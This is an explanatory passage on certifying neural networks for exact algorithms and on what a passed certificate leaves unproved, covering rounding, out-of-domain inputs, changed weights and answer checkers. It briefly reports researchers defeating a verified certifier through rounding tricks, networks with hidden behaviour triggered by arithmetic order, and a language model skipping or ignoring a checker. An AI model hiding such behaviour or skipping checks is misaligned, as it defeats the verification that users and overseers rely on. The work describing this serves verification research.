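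MAKER comes closer to meeting the condition, because the model receives only the current prompt, so each new call works like a reset. The number of prompts is still a problem. Twenty disks can be arranged in 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) ways, and each extra disk triples that number, so no finite set of tests covers puzzles of every size.

A narrower interface would help here, as it did for sorting. If ordinary code kept track of the pegs, the model would need only the top disk on each peg and one bit showing whether the smallest disk moved last. With 20 disks, each peg either has one of 20 disks on top or is empty, so there are at most 21³ × 2 = 18,522 cases. A tester could check them all and certify the model for this puzzle, provided that its weights never change and it always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Newer models probably make fewer errors per step than those in these studies,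 but they would still have to meet both conditions.

For tasks with exact rules, a language model can also write a program for a computer to run. On one set of puzzles, Guo and colleagues found that models reached 76% to 94% accuracy with tools such as program interpreters and 17% to 42% without them. If the model writes one program for the whole task, the tester can try to prove that program correct instead of certifying each of the model's steps.

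## What does a passed check leave unproved?

A certificate proves that a network follows a specification on a stated set of inputs, provided that the surrounding code and the computer's arithmetic work as assumed. If any of these parts is wrong, a network can pass the whole check and still give wrong answers.

### The wrong specification

One of the networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified calculates US income tax from the 2024 rate schedule. For single and joint filers with incomes up to $2 million, its result is always within $1.90 of the tax given by the schedule. Anyone who uses it for a later year will get the tax for 2024, and the certificate will still be valid. The researchers warn that their method would certify an outdated schedule just as readily as a current one.

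The 2024 figures in their lab notebook came from memory, so they later compared all 14 thresholds and both standard deductions with the tax authority's announcement, and all of them matched. If a threshold had been wrong, comparing the network with the reference calculation could not have revealed it, because both would have contained the same mistake. Even the correct schedule doesn't give every taxpayer's exact tax, because people with less than $100,000 of taxable income use a table with coarser steps, which can differ from the schedule by a few dollars.

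### Errors in the surrounding code

The quicksort certificate of Cai and colleagues relies on a single array of ten digits. Ordinary code compares the elements. Suppose this code compared numbers as text, as some programming languages do by default. Text order puts "10" before "9" because 1 comes before 9. Text order and numeric order agree for single digits, so the network would pass its check and then sort 9, 10 into 10, 9.

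The actions in the environment can fail in a similar way. If the code stored each pointer in 8 bits, a pointer that moved past 255 would return to 0. This would happen on an array of 300 elements, but the test array is too short to show it. The controller would still choose the right action for every observation it received.

The program that issues a certificate must also be trusted. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) proves the theory behind a certifier using the proof assistant Rocq. The certifier itself is a separate Python program without such a proof, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

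### Inputs outside the stated domain

A certificate doesn't cover inputs outside its domain, and the networks of Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no warning when they receive such an input. The table shows some examples, each with a simple check the calling program can make.

| Network | Input outside the domain | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | A date that doesn't exist | Some weekday | Validate the date |
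| Sudoku | A grid with empty cells | "Invalid" | Count the filled cells |
| Hydrogen counter for molecules | An atom with too many bonds | No hydrogen atoms | Compare the bonds with the atom's limit |
| Income tax | An income above $2 million | A tax with a growing error | Flag the income |
| Gene finder | An unknown letter | "Not in a gene" | Check the letters |

The last case could easily arise in practice, because DNA files often use the letter N where the sequencing machine could not read a base. The network's answer would look like an ordinary result.

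### How much did the network learn?

In Cai and colleagues' experiments, people chose how to split each task into subprograms, and the training traces contained that split. For topological sort, the looping and recursive traces have the same moves and writes in the same order. They differ only in where calls begin, and therefore in where the network clears its memory. A sceptic could say that people had already found the algorithm and the network merely copied it.

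Cai and colleagues reply that the training set can be much smaller than the verification set, so the network still had to handle step sequences it had never seen. The network did generalise, but only from some cases of a known procedure to others. It did not discover the procedure, and Cai and colleagues leave building models that find recursive structure themselves to future work.

This limits what the experiments show about learning, but it doesn't weaken the certificate.

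### Does the proof hold in the computer's arithmetic?

Many proofs about networks treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The common format float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but not the next one. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

Float32 arithmetic gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because rounding removes the 1 in the first step. The result is 1 if the subtraction is done first or if the format has more digits.

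Every unit in a network adds up many terms, and a chip that splits the work among parallel processors may add them in a different order each time, which can change the result. *TAO* (2025) lists other causes of variation, such as software that merges several operations into one. Testing a case once therefore doesn't always show what the network will output next time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove a condition under which the order makes no difference. Suppose all of a layer's inputs, weights and biases are short binary fractions. Every term that a unit adds up is then a whole multiple of some small step g. Let M be the sum of the terms' absolute values, counted in steps:

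M = (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b|) / g.

If M is at most 2^24 for every unit and every input in the domain, the float32 network gives exactly the same output as a network with exact arithmetic. Any partial sum, in any order, is a whole number of steps between −M and M. Float32 can store all of these numbers, so it never has to round. The layer's outputs are then exact, and the same argument applies to the next layer. (The theorem also requires g to be within the range of sizes that float32 can represent.)

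In the example, the true total is 1, but M is 2^25 + 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. For the certified networks with a fixed set of inputs, the largest M is 2.1 million, about an eighth of the limit. But M is hard to guess. The researchers expected values below 1,024 in the day-of-week network and found 1.3 million.

When the theorem applies, testing every case once in float32 is a proof for every order of summation. Several common settings break it:

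- TF32, a mode in which Nvidia's chips round the inputs of each multiplication to 11 significant bits.
- Automatic switching to 16-bit numbers.
- "Fast-math" options that rearrange sums and use lower precision.
- Winograd and Fourier methods for convolution, which calculate different intermediate values.
- Flush-to-zero, which replaces the tiniest numbers with 0.

### Weights that are not short fractions

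A weight of 0.01 has no short binary form, so M becomes enormous. For such networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculate the largest total rounding error possible, whatever the order of operations. If a score clears its threshold by more than this bound, rounding can't change the decision. For the network that reads Roman numerals, the total error is at most 0.0088, and it would take an error of 0.5 to change the answer.

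The bound is much looser for the tax network. With exact arithmetic, the result would be within about two cents of the schedule, but rounding could add up to $1.88 of error. Most of that error comes from a part of the network that adds −30 and cancels it with +30.

Murray used a similar cancellation to defeat a formally verified certifier. The certifier proves that no small change to an image will alter the network's label for it, but its proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray took a network that recognises handwritten digits, added one million to every unit in its last hidden layer, and subtracted the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in float32 it made the rounding errors about a million times larger.

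The altered network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but for 24 of these Murray found an image within the certified distance that got a different label. The same search found none for the unaltered network. Rounding therefore seems unlikely to cause such failures by accident at ordinary distances, but someone who controls the weights can cause them deliberately. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when sums are computed in a particular order or at a particular precision.

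A tester could also apply the rounding bound to a small trained detector by checking that its score clears the threshold in every case. The bound doesn't cover the LSTM controllers of Cai and colleagues, because they use smooth functions whose values computers also have to round. The certificates for those controllers are safest on the hardware and software that ran the check, so the tester should repeat the check on a new machine.

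### The distance limit

The shortest-path network easily satisfies the condition, with an M of at most 8,197, but its design limits the distances it can output. Closeness starts at 4,096 at the source and cannot fall below 0, so the network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096.

The network passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes. No such test could have revealed the limit, because a shortest route through 200 nodes has at most 199 edges, each of length at most 5, for a total length of at most 995. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the proof to predict where the network would fail, then confirmed the prediction. On a path with edges of length 1, the first node the network gets wrong is 4,097 edges from the source, and with edges of length 5 it is 820 edges away.

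In 16-bit arithmetic, the network is wrong from the first edge. The float16 format has 11 significant bits, so between 2,048 and 4,096 it can store only even numbers. After one edge of length 5, the closeness should be 4,091, but it rounds to 4,092, which gives a distance of 4 instead of 5.

A calling program can treat any output of 4,096 as a warning. This also flags nodes that are exactly 4,096 away and nodes that the source cannot reach.

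The maze network's local proof covers grids of every size, but the network keeps running totals that grow with every round, so the theorem guarantees exact float32 results only up to 1,398,101 rounds. In float16, errors appeared in a 40-cell corridor when the network ran for 684 rounds. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant bits, they appeared at 88 rounds.

### What happens when the weights change?

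A certificate holds for only one set of weights, so it no longer applies after further training, removal of small weights or conversion to another number format. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues made copies with just one weight changed, most of the copies were no longer exact.

Training can also destroy the properties that made the proof easy. Suppose it changes two weights from 1 to 1.0001, which float32 stores as 8,389,447 steps of size 2^(−23). If a unit adds the two weights, M is 16,778,894, above the limit of 2^24. The network might still be correct, but the tester would have to use the looser rounding bound.

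Replacing a lost certificate can take little work. The set of step sequences that Cai and colleagues construct depends on the correct program and the environment, not on the weights, so a tester can reuse it and only has to repeat the runs. Most certificates for the written networks took a few seconds each. Extracting a state machine takes more work, because a retrained network may need a new machine and a new proof. Designs that add tasks without changing the old weights, such as the one with combinators, avoid the need to replace certificates.

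### Checking each answer instead

A user may not need to know that a network is always right if they can tell whether its latest answer is right. Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this idea for ordinary software in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. A *program checker* runs alongside a program and tests its output on each input. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) explains that the checker must run faster than any correct program for the task. This prevents it from simply solving the problem again, perhaps with the same mistake.

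Sorting is a good example. A checker first confirms that the output is in order, which takes one pass. It must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because a program that always returned 1, 2, 3 would pass the first test. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* describes a quick method. If the input numbers are a₁ to a_N and the output numbers are b₁ to b_N, the checker picks a random x and compares

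(x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) with (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N).

Suppose a network sorts 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. The checker picks a number x, subtracts each number in a list from x, and multiplies the results. With x = 5, the product is 24 for the input and 36 for the output, so the checker rejects the answer. If two lists of N numbers differ in more than order, their products agree for fewer than N values of x. With a million numbers and an x chosen at random from 10^18 possible values, the chance of missing such an error is below one in a trillion.

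The checker can give a weaker guarantee without reading the whole list. Ergün and colleagues pick random elements and look each one up by *binary search*, which starts in the middle of the list and keeps halving the part where the element should be. Any two elements found this way must be in the right order, because at some point a middle element separates the smaller from the larger. If the search finds all 300 elements picked at random from a million-element list, the Rule of Three gives 95% confidence that at least about 99% of the elements are in order. This takes about 6,000 comparisons. A similar test looks up random input elements in the output.

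Shortest paths are easy to check too. The source must have distance 0, and every other node's distance must equal the smallest sum of a neighbour's distance and the length of the connecting edge. If all edge lengths are positive and the source can reach every node, only the true distances meet both conditions. This check would catch the error at the 4,097th node after the source on a path with edges of length 1. The network gives that node a distance of 4,096, but its neighbours also have 4,096, so the smallest sum is 4,097.

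Answer checking works even when nobody knows which algorithm the network uses, so it could protect users of the faster sorting programs that Li and colleagues found through rewards. It also catches errors caused by rounding, changed weights or faulty surrounding code, unless the checker has the same fault. For example, if the surrounding code and the checker both compare numbers as text, the checker will accept 10, 9 as sorted.

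### Where answer checking falls short

A checker can reject a wrong answer but usually can't correct it. Kong and colleagues therefore propose returning the network's answer if it passes the check and falling back on an exact solver if it fails. Every answer the system returns then obeys the rules, however unreliable the network is. They recommend this approach when the rules are strict and explicit, checking takes much less computation than solving, and mistakes have serious consequences. They also insist that the check be compulsory, because a language model that merely has access to a checker may skip it or ignore its result.

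The main argument for checking individual answers is that accuracy is an average over many inputs, whereas a check determines whether one particular answer is right. The average error rate of the Sudoku network that votes among 4,096 candidates doesn't show which answers are wrong, but a checker can detect each wrong answer in under a microsecond.

But the network adds little for Sudoku. According to Kong and colleagues, it takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. If the digits are already in a computer, running only the solver is more than 200 times faster. The fallback design makes more sense when exact solving is slow.

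For some tasks, a check covers only part of what makes an answer good. Kong and colleagues cite a delivery-routing problem with 100 stops and time limits, where repeated checks and corrections reduced the share of routes that broke a rule from 38.22% to 0.03%. This doesn't show that the routes that follow the rules are the shortest, which is much harder to check. In another of their examples, a language model corrects code using tests it wrote itself. Accuracy rose from 80% to 91%, but passing such tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that an exact check may take too long for some harder problems, and suggest partial checks that catch some errors.

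A network can sometimes make checking easier by supplying a proof with its answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) trains a transformer to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a problem that has short proofs. For example, 6 divides both 24 and 18, and any number that divides both must also divide their difference, which is 6. The verifier is designed so that any model has at most a small probability of convincing it of a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the model's success rate at proving right answers is only an average over some distribution of inputs. On unusual inputs, the user may get no proof and need another method.

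### Why not run ordinary code?

Checking a sum takes about as long as calculating it, so a user might as well run an ordinary program. The same is true of any task with a known, fast algorithm. Such programs can be verified very thoroughly. For example, the sorting library djbsort (2026) comes with tools that convert its compiled code into a series of minimum and maximum operations, then prove that these sort every array of the chosen size. Because the tools start from the compiled code, the proof doesn't assume that the compiler worked correctly. Cai and colleagues' certificates cover arrays of every size, but they depend on much more of the underlying software being correct.

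Bhattacharjee and colleagues think certified networks could be useful in models that combine learned and exact parts, on chips that run only neural networks, and as test cases with known answers.

A combined model doesn't always need a network for the exact part. In the Sudoku system NeurASP, for example, a network reads the digits and a conventional solver applies the rules. Kong and colleagues report that the digit reader needed 25 training examples, compared with 216,000 for a network that also had to learn the rules. The two networks had different tasks, but the difference shows how much training data a known rule can save.

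A certified network is more useful when the exact rule has to sit between learned layers on the same chip. The designer then has to round the values passed between the learned and certified parts, because a learned layer may output 0.9993 where the certified part requires 1. If training continues, the weights of the certified part also have to stay fixed.
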